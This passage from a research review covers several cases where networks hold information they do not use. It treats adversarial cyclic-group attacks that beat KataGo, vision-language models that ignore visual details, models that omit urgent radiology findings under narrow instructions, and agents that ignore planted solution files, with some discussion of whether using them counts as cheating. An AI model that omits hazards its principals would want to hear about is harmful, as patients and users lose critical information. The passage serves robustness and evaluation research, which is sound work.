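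The lamp in the earlier example was irrelevant to the agent's reward, but a cyclic group matters to KataGo's, because KataGo is rewarded for winning and losing such a group can turn a win into a loss. The reward therefore depends on whether a cyclic group is safe or doomed, but self-play produced too few examples to teach KataGo the difference. Suppose a network gives itself a 99% chance of winning positions that it is certain to lose. Each one adds about 6.6 bits to the penalty under the usual log loss. If one position in a million is like this, the average penalty rises by 0.0000066 bits, which could easily have almost no effect on training. At one in 1,250, it rises by 0.0053 bits, or 800 times as much.

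This suggests that we can tell a gap in coverage from an irrelevant feature by making the situation more common in training without changing the reward. If the mistake now lowers the agent's reward, training can correct it. If the mistake still doesn't affect the reward, as with the lamp, more examples won't help and the objective has to change.

KataGo's developer in effect ran this test by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with cyclic groups, beginning in December 2022. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even at only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won again with a variant of the same attack.

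Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks and two other repairs. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo against it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer.

| Go network | Adversary | Visits by the Go program | Adversary's win rate |
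|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, before the repair | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Original cyclic | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, with more such training | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with positions from newer attacks added | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
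| After nine rounds against adversaries | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds against adversaries | New cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds against adversaries | New cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows use different amounts of search, so their results can't be ranked on a single scale. The repairs helped, since the defended networks took more compute to beat and some attacks failed once KataGo searched more. But every defended network still lost often to some newly trained adversary, and most of the reliable attacks were still cyclic. To a person, the variants differ only slightly in the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it, and are about equally easy to defend against. The networks learned to handle the rings they were trained on but generalised poorly to others. Covering a gap therefore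 takes enough variety as well as enough examples, and producing varied attacks took a lot of compute. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo against them.

The cause is less certain. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. The vision transformer's losses are evidence against convolution as the cause, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They suspect self-play, in which an agent's only opponent shares its misjudgements and is therefore unlikely to exploit them.

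The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests don't show how KataGo's 2025 and 2026 networks would do against a newly trained adversary. KataGo has since added support for transformer networks, but the result with the vision transformer gives little reason to expect this change alone to remove the vulnerability.

It is also unclear where in the network the signal gets lost. Tseng and colleagues found a second kind of attack that doesn't use rings and won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops it from taking one back. The network has an input that marks moves this rule forbids, so the signal isn't lost at the input.

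Tseng and colleagues write that Go programs fail to represent cyclic shapes, but the evidence doesn't settle this. When Wang and colleagues changed a single stone to break a ring, a few channels in layer 26 of KataGo's network changed strongly, and training on cyclic positions had altered the same channels. The original network may therefore have encoded some information about the ring but still evaluated it wrongly. Win rates can't distinguish that from a failure to encode the ring at all.

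## Features that are represented but do not affect the answer

Vision-language models answer questions about images. Researchers can tell a failure to encode a feature from a failure to use it more easily in these models than in KataGo, because an image passes through separate parts of the model that they can probe one at a time. In several recent experiments, probes detected a feature that had little or no effect on the answer.

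### From image to answer

*Anchored, Not Graded* (Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026) describes how Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open-weight model, gets from an image to an answer. The model cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 256 square patches and turns each patch into a list of 1,280 numbers. A vision encoder with 32 layers processes the patches together. A merger then combines each block of four neighbouring patches, leaving 64 visual tokens of 2,048 numbers each. The language model processes these tokens together with the question's tokens in another 36 layers. It computes the first token of its answer from the activations at the last token of the prompt, called the answer position.

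Tokens exchange information only through attention, so a detail of the image can affect the answer only if attention carries it from the visual tokens towards the answer position. If the encoder or the merger drops the detail, the loss is called loss at encoding. Loss in use means that the detail survives encoding but does not change the output, whether it stays in the visual tokens or reaches the answer position in a form a probe can read.

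### Blurring the evidence

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested six models on three benchmarks of visual questions, such as whether a photograph contains a spoon. Software located the region that each question was about and blurred it. Zhang then compared the probabilities that the model gave to each possible next token t, before and after blurring:

KL = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / p_blurred(t)]

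This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if no probability changes. Zhang counted the model as insensitive on a question if the divergence was below 0.05, which was true of 40% to 97% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark. Probabilities can still change below this threshold. For example, if the probability of "yes" falls from 90% to 80% and that of "no" rises from 10% to 20%, the divergence is 0.037 with natural logarithms.

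To test whether the encoders registered the blur, Zhang used 83 questions on which one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, was insensitive to it. Probes on each model's own encoder distinguished blurred images from clean ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The models' most likely next token changed on only 2% to 11% of the same questions. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71. This overstates the contrast, because random guessing by the probe would still produce a gap of about 0.4 or more.

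More seriously, the probe detects the blur, not the feature the question asks about. A blurred dog may still be recognisable as a dog, and then the answer should stay the same. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of questions wrong in the fifth where its answers were least sensitive to the blur, and none in the most sensitive fifth. On another, it got 15% wrong in the least sensitive fifth and 25% in the most sensitive. An unchanged answer is therefore only sometimes a sign of trouble. Blurring the whole image left only 6% of questions below the threshold, compared with about 42% when Zhang blurred just the region, so the model does use images.

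Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blurred whole images in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects were unrecognisable. On average across twelve benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer at every step on 32% of questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 29%, and LLaVA-v1.6-7B on 48%. On a benchmark that asks whether an object is present, blurring reduced overall accuracy from 93% to 57%, but about half of the answers never changed, and 93% of those were correct. Zhou and colleagues conclude that benchmarks reward answers that don't depend on visual detail.

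But a model that examined the sharp image carefully could produce the same result if it said "no" whenever it could not see the object. Its original "no" answers would then stay the same at every step, and so would their accuracy. A better test is to change the image so that the right answer changes too.

### Three-legged ostriches

Zhou and colleagues ran such a test with 197 pairs of images from an existing dataset. One pair shows a normal ostrich with two legs and an edited one with three, and the model is asked how many legs the animal has. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly on 138 of the normal images but on only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of the 138 normal images it got right, it gave the same answer for the edited version. This is the effect of a language prior, a tendency to give the answer that usually goes with the words of the question, whatever the image shows.

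They trained a small non-linear probe at every layer to read the count from the answer position, and considered only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on held-out examples. When the model gave the familiar count for an edited image, the probe at some middle layer had assigned the true count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model. In later layers, the familiar count became dominant. In the cases where no middle-layer probe favoured the true count, it may never have reached the answer position in a readable form.

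Next, they used activation patching on the 3B model, swapping the edited image's activations at the answer position into the run on the normal image, one layer at a time. They measured how far each swap shifted the output from the familiar count towards the true one, in logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities). Swaps in the first half of the network had hardly any effect. The average shift was 0.067 for a swap at the start of layer 27, 0.227 just after that layer's attention step, and 0.301 at the last layer.

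Attention brings in information from other tokens, so most of what moved the output seems to have come from elsewhere in the prompt at layer 27 or later, not from the count that the probes read at the answer position in earlier layers. A swap at the last layer replaces everything the output depends on, so the shift of 0.301 is the full effect of the edit. This shift multiplies the odds of the true count over the familiar one by only about 1.35, which is seldom enough to change the answer.

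Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned only the language part of the 3B model on such pairs, and accuracy on the images they analysed rose from 11.6% to 65.2%. So the encoder can't have been the main obstacle, unless the model memorised the edited images.

Language priors do not always override the image. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, recoloured objects in photographs, such as a banana turned purple. Six models named the colour in the image 64% to 79% of the time. When the question mentioned "the banana" instead of "the object", the probability of the colour in the image fell by only 4 to 9 percentage points. Perhaps priors override colour less easily than count because colour is easier to extract from an image.

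### Slant and printed text

Models also fail on images without familiar objects, which a prior about ostriches can't explain. *Anchored, Not Graded* (Zhang et al.) tested models on pictures of two flat, dotted surfaces that met at an angle. The dots' size and shape were the only cue to how steeply the surfaces slanted. Models from six families gave the same few answers repeatedly, mostly 0° and ±45°, and their median errors were above 40°. Neither more detailed prompts nor four labelled examples helped. On 400 test images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave only three different answers, one of them 208 times.

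Yet a linear readout of the visual tokens could predict the slant in all three models tested this way. It explained 83% of the variance in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 89% in both LLaVA-1.5-7B and PaliGemma-3B, and gave a different angle for most images. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the readout was still off by 14.5° on average. Fine-tuning that model on 2,000 labelled images cut the average error of its answers from 48.3° to 4.7°, which suggests that the visual tokens held more information about slant than the linear readout recovered. The answers still clustered, but the model now gave 171 different ones.

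The angles the models gave most often are round numbers, which are common in text, and this suggests an output bias. Zhang and colleagues recorded only the number each model wrote, so slant might have changed the probabilities of other numbers without showing up in their results. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the training objective contributes. Language models are trained to predict tokens with a cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability given to the correct token. If the answer is 42, the loss is the same whether the model puts the remaining probability on 43 or on 90.

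*VLMs Read Aloud* (Shi, 2026) found a similar loss with text inside images. Shi took the passages needed to answer 300 questions, rendered them as images, and had each model answer separately from the original text, the image, and its own transcript of the image. The comparison included only questions for which the right answer appeared word for word in a second transcript, so the model could certainly read it. With characters 15 pixels high, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 70.8% correctly from the original text, 66.4% from its transcript and 55.7% from the image. The 10.7-point gap between transcript and image can't be due to missing knowledge or weak reasoning, because the same model did better from its own transcript.

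Larger models in the same family read more of the text but used it no better. The gap was 11.3 points in the 2B version and 14.0 in the 32B version. Enlarging the characters to a height of 24 pixels reduced the gap to 3.8 points in the 8B version. Models that reason in writing before they answer had little or no gap, apparently because they quote the text in their reasoning. When Shi made GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking skip its reasoning, its gap rose from −1.5 to 11.2 points. Among the newest models, GPT-6.1 had a gap of 3.6 points and Gemini 4 had none, but Shi tested these on only 90 questions.

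### Matching points across two images

The most detailed attempt to locate such a loss is *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), by another researcher called Zhang. Zhang marked a reference point or shape in one image and asked which of four candidates in a second image matched it, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. In the easiest version, the match was an exact copy of the reference shape, and in the hardest it was the same part of a different object, such as the wing of another bird.

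On exact copies of unnamed squiggles, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% correctly. A readout that compared the activations at the marked locations got 100%, but this is weak evidence about the model, because the two shapes have identical pixels and the readout is given the locations, which the model has to find itself. A fairer probe, which read only the answer position, got 64%. The choice of probe therefore accounts for more than half of the apparent 59-point loss.

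The remaining 23 points could be due to output bias, such as a preference for the letter A. Zhang checked this by fitting a correction to the probabilities of the four letters on separate examples. The probe still beat the corrected answers by 21.3 points. In the 2B version of the model, however, the correction closed the gap for shapes that have names. In the 8B version, the gap was almost the same for named and unnamed shapes, although earlier work had suggested that models fail to match shapes because they have no names for them.

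The probe might also have been reading something that the rest of the model doesn't use. When Zhang removed the activations along the probe's directions, or made them two or four times as strong, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. The same edit had no effect on a task that the model mostly got right, matching points between two photographs of the same scene. So the probe can read a correct answer that doesn't affect the output, even when the output is also correct. For the squiggles, the model compares the shapes and the result reaches the answer position, but not in a form that the output layers use. It is unclear whether the model fails to use this result or the result is a by-product of some other computation.

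Qwen3-VL-8B did poorly at matching parts of different objects for another reason. It answered 44% correctly, and the probe at the answer position did no better. A readout at the marked locations scored about 16 points higher than that probe, so the visual tokens held information about the match that never reached the answer position. That information could only get there through attention heads, the units within each layer that select which tokens to collect information from. Zhang identified 32 heads through which the second image's tokens attend to the first. Making these heads spread their attention evenly over the first image cut accuracy on squiggles by 17 points, to about chance. No control set of heads lowered it by more than 4 points.

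Zhang then tried to repair the problem by training only the weights that determine where these heads attend, about 0.02% of the model, on 2,000 examples of matching parts. The table also includes InternVL3.5-8B, in which he had found 16 such heads.

| What Zhang trained | Qwen3-VL-8B, matching parts | InternVL3.5-8B, matching parts | Qwen3-VL-8B, squiggles | InternVL3.5-8B, squiggles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
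| Nothing | 43.0% | 35.4% | 41.4% | 52.6% |
| The comparison heads | 71.2% | 60.5% | 55.1% | 36.6% |
| Random heads in the same layers | 67.7% | 58.4% | 45.1% | 47.4% |
| A similar number of weights across all layers | 79.2% | 72.8% | 40.2% | 49.2% |

The repair worked and also helped on other matching benchmarks, but it made InternVL3.5-8B much worse at squiggles. Training random heads worked almost as well, so the result is weak evidence that the information is lost in these particular heads. It is better evidence that the visual tokens already contained the information and that a model can learn to use it from a few thousand examples whose answers depend on it.

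### When one input makes another redundant

If so little training can repair the loss, it is natural to ask why the original training didn't prevent it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the question and a rough impression of the scene are often enough to predict the right answer. Conditional mutual information makes this precise:

I(Y; X | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z)

Let Y be the right answer, X the image and Z the question. H(Y | Z) is the average uncertainty about the answer, in bits, for someone who knows the question. H(Y | X, Z) is the average uncertainty left after they also see the image. The difference is the information the image adds. This measure resembles usable information, but it assumes that the reader has unlimited computing power and already knows the question before seeing the image.

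Suppose a training set asks how many legs an ostrich has, and every image shows either two legs or three. The image always determines the answer, so H(Y | X, Z) is zero, and the information the image adds equals the uncertainty that remains given the question alone.

| Images with three legs | Bits the image adds per question |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.469 |
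| 1 in 2 | 1 |

Counting legs could lower the cross-entropy by at most these amounts, compared with a model that knows only how common each answer is. If no training image shows three legs, the model gains nothing by counting. More data of the same kind won't change this, because the number of bits the image adds per question stays the same.

The same reasoning predicts the opposite failure in robots. A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, and in its training data the image alone may reveal the instruction. Xie and Alanwar, who credit Lian and colleagues with this explanation, tested it in the simulated benchmark LIBERO. In the LIBERO-Goal task set, ten tasks share the same scene. If all ten are equally common, the instruction adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information about the task beyond what the image provides. In LIBERO-Object,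 each task has its own arrangement of objects, so the instruction adds nothing.

In one experiment, researchers kept the scene fixed and gave a robot model, OpenVLA-OFT, the instruction for a different task that was possible there. The model carried out the new instruction in 97% of trials in the LIBERO-Goal benchmark. In LIBERO-Object, it did so in at most 1% of trials, and in at least 97% it did the task it had learned for that scene. Replacing the instruction with gibberish barely changed its success rate in LIBERO-Object. A single model trained on both kinds of scene followed the new instruction in 98% of LIBERO-Goal trials and 0% of LIBERO-Object trials, so a network can follow instructions in one kind of scene while ignoring them in another.

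However, zero conditional information allows a model to ignore an input but doesn't force it to, just as a model may or may not merge two states that no task separates. In LIBERO-Object, the instruction and the layout each identify the task, so once one is known, the other adds no information about which task to do. A model could therefore ignore either one or use both. A second robot model, π0.5, followed the new instruction in 28% of LIBERO-Object trials, did the scene's usual task in 30%, and completed neither in 42%.

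Xie and Alanwar also tried to make a model ignore its instructions. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal with a coloured square in the corner of every image, using a different colour for each of the ten tasks. The square made the instruction redundant, so on the simplest version of the account, the model should have started to rely on the square. But when the two conflicted, the model still followed the instruction in 92% of trials, compared with 93% for a model trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it did the task indicated by the square in only 7% to 8% of trials.

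Their explanation is that the model could already use instructions before fine-tuning, which left hardly any error for the square to reduce. This fits the experiments in which image classifiers relied on the more available of two equally predictive features. The conditional-information account therefore needs a second part. Redundancy makes an input dispensable, and how easily the model can already use each redundant input affects which one it drops. The robot results support the first part only through comparisons between sets of tasks that also differ in other ways. The one experiment that changed redundancy directly did not have the predicted effect.

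### Weak encoders and missing knowledge

Some visual failures do begin in the encoder. Xie and Alanwar cite earlier work in which models built on CLIP, a widely used vision encoder, failed on pairs of images that look clearly different to people but that CLIP encodes almost identically. They also describe a study of twelve models that take speech as input. When a speaker's voice contradicted the words, as when someone who sounded young claimed to be elderly, the models' answers matched the words 64% of the time. The deeper layers of the speech encoders had suppressed pitch and volume, and the language models often did not use the information about the voice that reached them.

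A model may also recognise an object but not know the fact needed to answer the question. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) used a series of tests to sort the errors of four models. Their questions required both recognition and knowledge, such as where the insect in a photograph comes from. They counted an entity as recognised if the model answered yes to its name and no to three wrong names. If the model recognised the entity but answered the question wrongly, they repeated the question with the name included. A correct answer then suggests that the model knew the fact but could not recall it from the image.

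| Outcome, as a share of all questions | Famous people, landmarks, logos and paintings | Plants and animals |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the entity | 9–23% | 6–26% |
| Recognised it, but answered correctly only when given the name | 14–21% | 13–21% |
| Recognised it, and still answered wrongly when given the name | 37–38% | 51–64% |

The ranges cover the four models, and the remaining answers were correct. Missing knowledge was usually the largest category, so most of these errors were not cases of visual information going unused. The best candidates for that are the errors that remained after recognition but were fixed by giving the model the name, which made up between about a sixth and just over a third of the errors remaining after recognition. The shares would differ for ordinary questions, because Vo and colleagues removed every question that any of the models could answer without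 the image.

They also warn that the labels describe test results, not causes. For example, a model may be able to confirm a name it could never have produced, and putting that name in the question then gives the model information it didn't have. The fact gets the label "known but not recalled", even though the failure was partly one of recognition.

The models' internal activations did little to separate the last two categories. Vo and colleagues trained probes to predict, before the model answered, whether a fact was missing or merely out of reach. The best probe averaged 53.5 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 49.8 for random guessing. Asking the question again with the name included is slower and requires someone who knows the name, but for now it tells the two apart more reliably.

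## Signals that models could report or use but pass over

Vo and colleagues found that models could sometimes answer a question about a picture only after the question named the object in it. The instruction can also matter, as when a model describes a collapsed lung if a user asks for every finding but may leave it out if the user asks about something else on the same scan. This is loss in report or action, which Shin measured in language and vision models. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) looked for a related failure in software agents by putting each task's answer where the agents would come across it.

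### One scan, three instructions

Shin built 64 short radiology texts by pairing each of 8 descriptions of a lung nodule with each of 8 urgent findings, such as a tension pneumothorax (a collapsed lung with air trapped under pressure). In June 2026, four models received every text under each of three instructions: an open one ("report all clinically significant findings"), a focused one ("provide a detailed work-up of the nodule"), and a strict one ("report only the nodule; do not mention anything else").

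Let R be 1 if a model reports the urgent finding in a text and 0 if it does not. The inattentional gap for that text is

IG = R_open − R_task

and a model's overall gap is the average over texts with R_open = 1. Texts on which the model fails even under the open instruction don't count, because they could reflect a lack of ability. On the remaining texts, the gap is the share of findings that the model drops when the instruction is narrower.

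A second experiment resembled the gorilla studies. Shin pasted a yellow star or a translucent disc onto the left or right lung in 12 chest images, which gave 48 pictures. Models were told to "carefully count the pairs of ribs" in the narrow task and to "describe everything you see, including anything unexpected or artificial" in the open one. The table shows how often each model reported the urgent finding in the texts and the star in the images.

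| Model | Finding, open | Finding, detailed work-up | Finding, nodule only | Star, open | Star, counting ribs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% | 79% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% | 88% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% | 79% | 50% |

The 8% and 9% are probably too low. The two language models that judged the responses read only the first 1,500 characters of each, so they would have missed a finding that came near the end of a long work-up. Three weeks later, Shin repeated the focused instruction and gave the judges the full responses. The two GPT models now reported the finding in 19% to 20% of responses. Their vendor may have updated them between the tests, so truncation may not explain the whole difference. The GPT models still left out about four urgent findings in five, while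 completing the nodule work-up about nine times in ten.

The effect was weaker in 36 driving texts, each describing a vehicle ahead and a separate hazard, such as a child entering the road. When instructed to report the lead vehicle's status, the four models still mentioned 58% to 97% of the hazards. Under the strict instruction, they mentioned 8% to 33%. Shin attributes the weaker effect to a child in the road being more salient than a lesion on a scan. That is plausible, but Shin did not measure salience separately, and the two sets of texts also differ in subject and in the amount of detail the task requires.

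A weakness of the image results is that the open instruction mentions unexpected and artificial things, which gives models a hint as well as a wider task. Under that instruction, GPT-4o reported an artificial object in 36% of images that had none, but no model did so while counting ribs. The set of 12 images also contained two duplicates, a labelled drawing and a photograph of X-ray equipment, though leaving these out did not reverse any comparison. In a pilot with real X-rays, one model reported an enlarged heart when asked openly but omitted it when counting ribs. The judges disagreed too often about real findings for Shin to give a rate.

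### Obedience or omission

One objection is that a model told "do not mention anything else" is merely obeying when it leaves out a finding. Shin replies that people also miss the gorilla because they were told to count passes, so following the instruction is how the omission happens, not a competing explanation for it. Shin adds that obedience increases the danger, because the more faithfully a model carries out a badly chosen task, the more it will leave out.

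The reply does not answer the objection to the strict condition. Nobody told the people counting passes to keep quiet about anything else, and those who missed the gorilla still did not mention it when asked afterwards. Shin's models were never asked a follow-up question. They would probably have answered one correctly, because the text would still have been in their input. The strict result mostly shows that these models obey an explicit instruction not to mention anything else.

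The focused instruction is much better evidence because it doesn't forbid the model from reporting other findings. A doctor who asks for a detailed work-up of a nodule would want to hear about a collapsed lung on the same scan. A model that omits it has followed the wording of the request but not its purpose.

Other parts of a prompt can also lead models to misjudge what a request covers, as Guo, Ren and colleagues found in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (2026). They showed models a table with three or four numbered blocks and a partition that hid the largest block from a "director" on the far side. The director then asked the model to move the largest block, and the correct choice was the largest one the director could see. First asking the models which blocks the director could see raised the share of replies that chose the hidden block by 12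 to 88 percentage points in six GPT models, including versions of GPT-6, even though the models mostly listed the visible blocks correctly. When the models were also told that the director knew of and referred to only the visible blocks, fewer than 1% of replies listed those blocks correctly but still chose the hidden one.

A correct report next to a wrong action is therefore weak evidence that a model failed to use what it reported, because asking for the report may have changed how the model understood the request. Shin avoids this problem by giving the open and narrow instructions in separate runs. But the models in Shin's study may similarly have taken "work-up of the nodule" to exclude everything else, and a sentence about scope might have corrected that.

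### How much the model writes

For 24 of the radiology texts, Shin varied the number of specific questions about the nodule from zero to three. The models reported every urgent finding when asked no specific questions, and almost none when asked one. When asked three, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 88% of the urgent findings, while the GPT models still reported none.

The answers averaged 189 characters with one question, 1,046 with three, and 1,770 with the open request. Shin concludes that whether a model reports an unrequested finding depends on how much it commits to writing about, since a short answer leaves no room for one. This explanation fits Haiku but not the GPT models, which also left the finding out of longer answers.

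Three larger models also received 24 texts. GPT-5 never reported the finding under either narrow instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it at most 9% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96% of cases. Opus still reported it in 96% of texts when Shin forbade it to mention any other finding or safety caveat and told it that doing so would count as failure. The GPT-5 result is less certain because the model often used up its output allowance on reasoning and returned nothing, which left only 9 texts for the focused comparison and 21 for the strict one.

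The prompt triggers the omission, because the same model reports the same finding under an open instruction. But Opus 4.8 received the same prompts as GPT-5 and mostly included the finding, so a narrow prompt is not enough to cause the omission. The difference most likely comes from training. Shin suggests that vendors differ in how they weigh following instructions against reporting dangers, but only the vendors could check this.

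*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes one way to train a medical model for such reporting. The model's developers prompted four other models to flag important issues separately from the requested output, even when asked to be brief, and used the answers as training examples. All four of these models scored higher with this prompt on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark. The benchmark measures much more than omissions, so the higher scores are only indirect evidence that the method reduces them.

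Shin's study is a single-author preprint that uses synthetic cases. Both judges, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also among the models tested. Scoring Haiku's responses with GPT-4o mini alone changed no rate by more than 5 percentage points, but this check did not cover GPT-4o mini's own responses. The 64 texts also share a few templates. Treating each text as independent gives a 95% interval of 2% to 14% for GPT-4o's 8% rate. Accounting for the templates widens the interval to 0% to 23%, and even its upper end is far below 100%.

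More realistic work provides some support. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites a study by Ismail and colleagues in which models covered administrative points well but often left out urgent ones, such as when to seek emergency care.

### The critic test and a proposed evaluation

Shin also tested whether a second model could catch the omissions. GPT-4o mini wrote a nodule report for each of 24 texts and mentioned none of the urgent findings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked each report against the original text for omitted critical findings and found all 24. On 24 matching texts with no urgent finding, it raised three false alerts. One was an objection to the advice about the nodule, two were about missing statements that something was normal or stable, and none involved an invented acute finding.

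These are small numbers. Even if the texts were independent, finding 24 out of 24 is compatible with a true recovery rate as low as 88%, and 3 false alerts in 24 with a true false-alert rate as high as 29% (one-sided 95% limits). The test was also easy, because the texts described the urgent findings in words and Sonnet had already reported nearly all such findings under the open instruction. The critic's success mostly confirms that an open instruction works. The test did not measure whether a critic would catch something that both models find hard to detect.

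Shin proposes "reporting-complete evaluation", which would make the comparison a condition for using a model in safety-critical work. A system built for a narrow task would have to report hazards it was not asked about at a rate no lower than a fixed fraction of its rate under an open instruction.

That rule would work better if it also set a minimum for the rate at which a model reports hazards when asked openly. Suppose the rate during the task must be at least 90% of the open rate. A model that reports 95% of hazards when asked openly and 80% during its task would fail, because its ratio is 84%. A model that reports 20% openly and 19% during its task would pass with a ratio of 95%, even though it misses about four in five hazards.

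### Solutions left where agents would see them

Engländer and colleagues studied agents, which are language models that work through a task by issuing commands and reading the results. They used Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real bugs in software projects), and AppWorld (everyday chores in simulated apps). In Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench, they put a complete solution in a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, they added a command and wrote in its help text that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

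Each agent attempted each task 10 times. A run counted as a discovery if the solution turned up in the output of one of the agent's commands, and as an interaction if any of its commands referred to the solution. If c out of n attempts at a task include an interaction, the estimated probability of at least one interaction in k attempts is

interaction@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If an agent uses the solution in 4 of 10 attempts, interaction@1 is 40% and interaction@2 is 1 − 15/45, or 67%. The table gives the rates for single attempts.

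| Model | Terminal-Bench, saw it | Terminal-Bench, used it | SWE-Bench, saw it | SWE-Bench, used it | AppWorld, saw it | AppWorld, used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 98.2% | 17.4% | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 53.4% | 5.9% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned on terminal tasks | 79.7% | 50.3% | 93.9% | 14.8% | 90.8% | 6.3% |

The discovery rates need careful interpretation. The AppWorld prompt required agents to run the help command before anything else, so nearly all of them were bound to see the solution command. In the other two benchmarks, an agent could count as having discovered the solution just by seeing solution.sh in a list of files.

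With the solutions in place, gpt-oss-120b's success rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 44.5% to 55.9%. It rose by only 1 point on SWE-Bench and 2.6 points on AppWorld, though an agent that ran the solution would have completed the task.

### Tools, reasoning effort and prompts

Engländer and colleagues ran two agent programs, SWE-agent and Terminus, on SWE-Bench with and without a file editor alongside the command line. Adding the editor lowered gpt-oss-120b's interaction rate from 16.0% to 8.4% in SWE-agent and from 17.4% to 11.3% in Terminus. The researchers conjecture that an agent with an editor starts editing straight away instead of looking around first. They write that removing the editor "roughly doubles" interaction, which fits the SWE-agent results but not the Terminus results, where the rate for a version of Command A fine-tuned on software tasks rose only from 19.0% to 21.5%.

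They also write that the settings with the most curiosity produce the best results on the original benchmarks. Their results support this for the prompts they compared but contradict it for tools. The editor tool lowered interaction but raised success on the unmodified tasks, for example from 34.1% to 40.4% for the fine-tuned Command A in Terminus.

More reasoning helped on two of the benchmarks. When gpt-oss-120b went from low to high reasoning effort, the share of Terminal-Bench runs in which it used a solution it had seen rose from 18% to 46%. On SWE-Bench, its overall interaction rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. On AppWorld, the rate stayed near zero at every reasoning level.

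For the prompts, they added increasingly direct advice and measured gpt-oss-120b's interaction on Terminal-Bench.

| Prompt | Used the solution |
|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 23.1% |
| Plus: explore the environment first | 29.3% |
| Plus: explore, and be curious | 30.1% |
| Plus: explore, and investigate every file you discover | 37.1% |
| A message on first sight of the file, asking what might be relevant | 53.3% |
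| Instructions to find and run the solution file | 95.0% |

The main Terminal-Bench results come from the prompt that tells agents to investigate every file. Agents that saw solution.sh but didn't open it were therefore ignoring an explicit instruction, whereas the models in Shin's study followed an instruction too closely. A narrow prompt cannot have caused the omission here, though a more specific prompt removed most of it. The agents could use the file, so this is also a failure to act on available information.

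### Whether using the solution looks like cheating

An agent might also leave the file alone because using a ready-made answer looks like cheating. Engländer and colleagues tested a related idea, that agents suspected a trap. For runs in which an agent saw the solution but didn't use it, they had GLM-4.7 classify the agent's reasoning over the next three turns. GLM-4.7 found no case of suspicion. In at most 4.9% of these runs, depending on the model and benchmark, the agent said it preferred its own approach. In at least half, its reasoning never mentioned the solution.

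When GLM-4.7 classified the runs, it had no category for an agent that thought using the solution would be cheating. If an agent avoided the file for that reason without saying so, GLM-4.7 would have put its run under "no acknowledgment" or "acknowledgment without investigation". On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution and then moved on in 45% of the classified runs, and some of these may have been cases of silent avoidance.

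The file names are better evidence against deliberate avoidance. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b opened the solution in 37.5% of runs when the file was called README.md and in 37.1% when it was called solution.sh. Opening a README doesn't look like cheating, so if agents were avoiding the solution because of its name, they should have opened the README noticeably more often. The effect of reasoning effort on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench also counts against deliberate avoidance, unless the extra reasoning somehow made agents less scrupulous.

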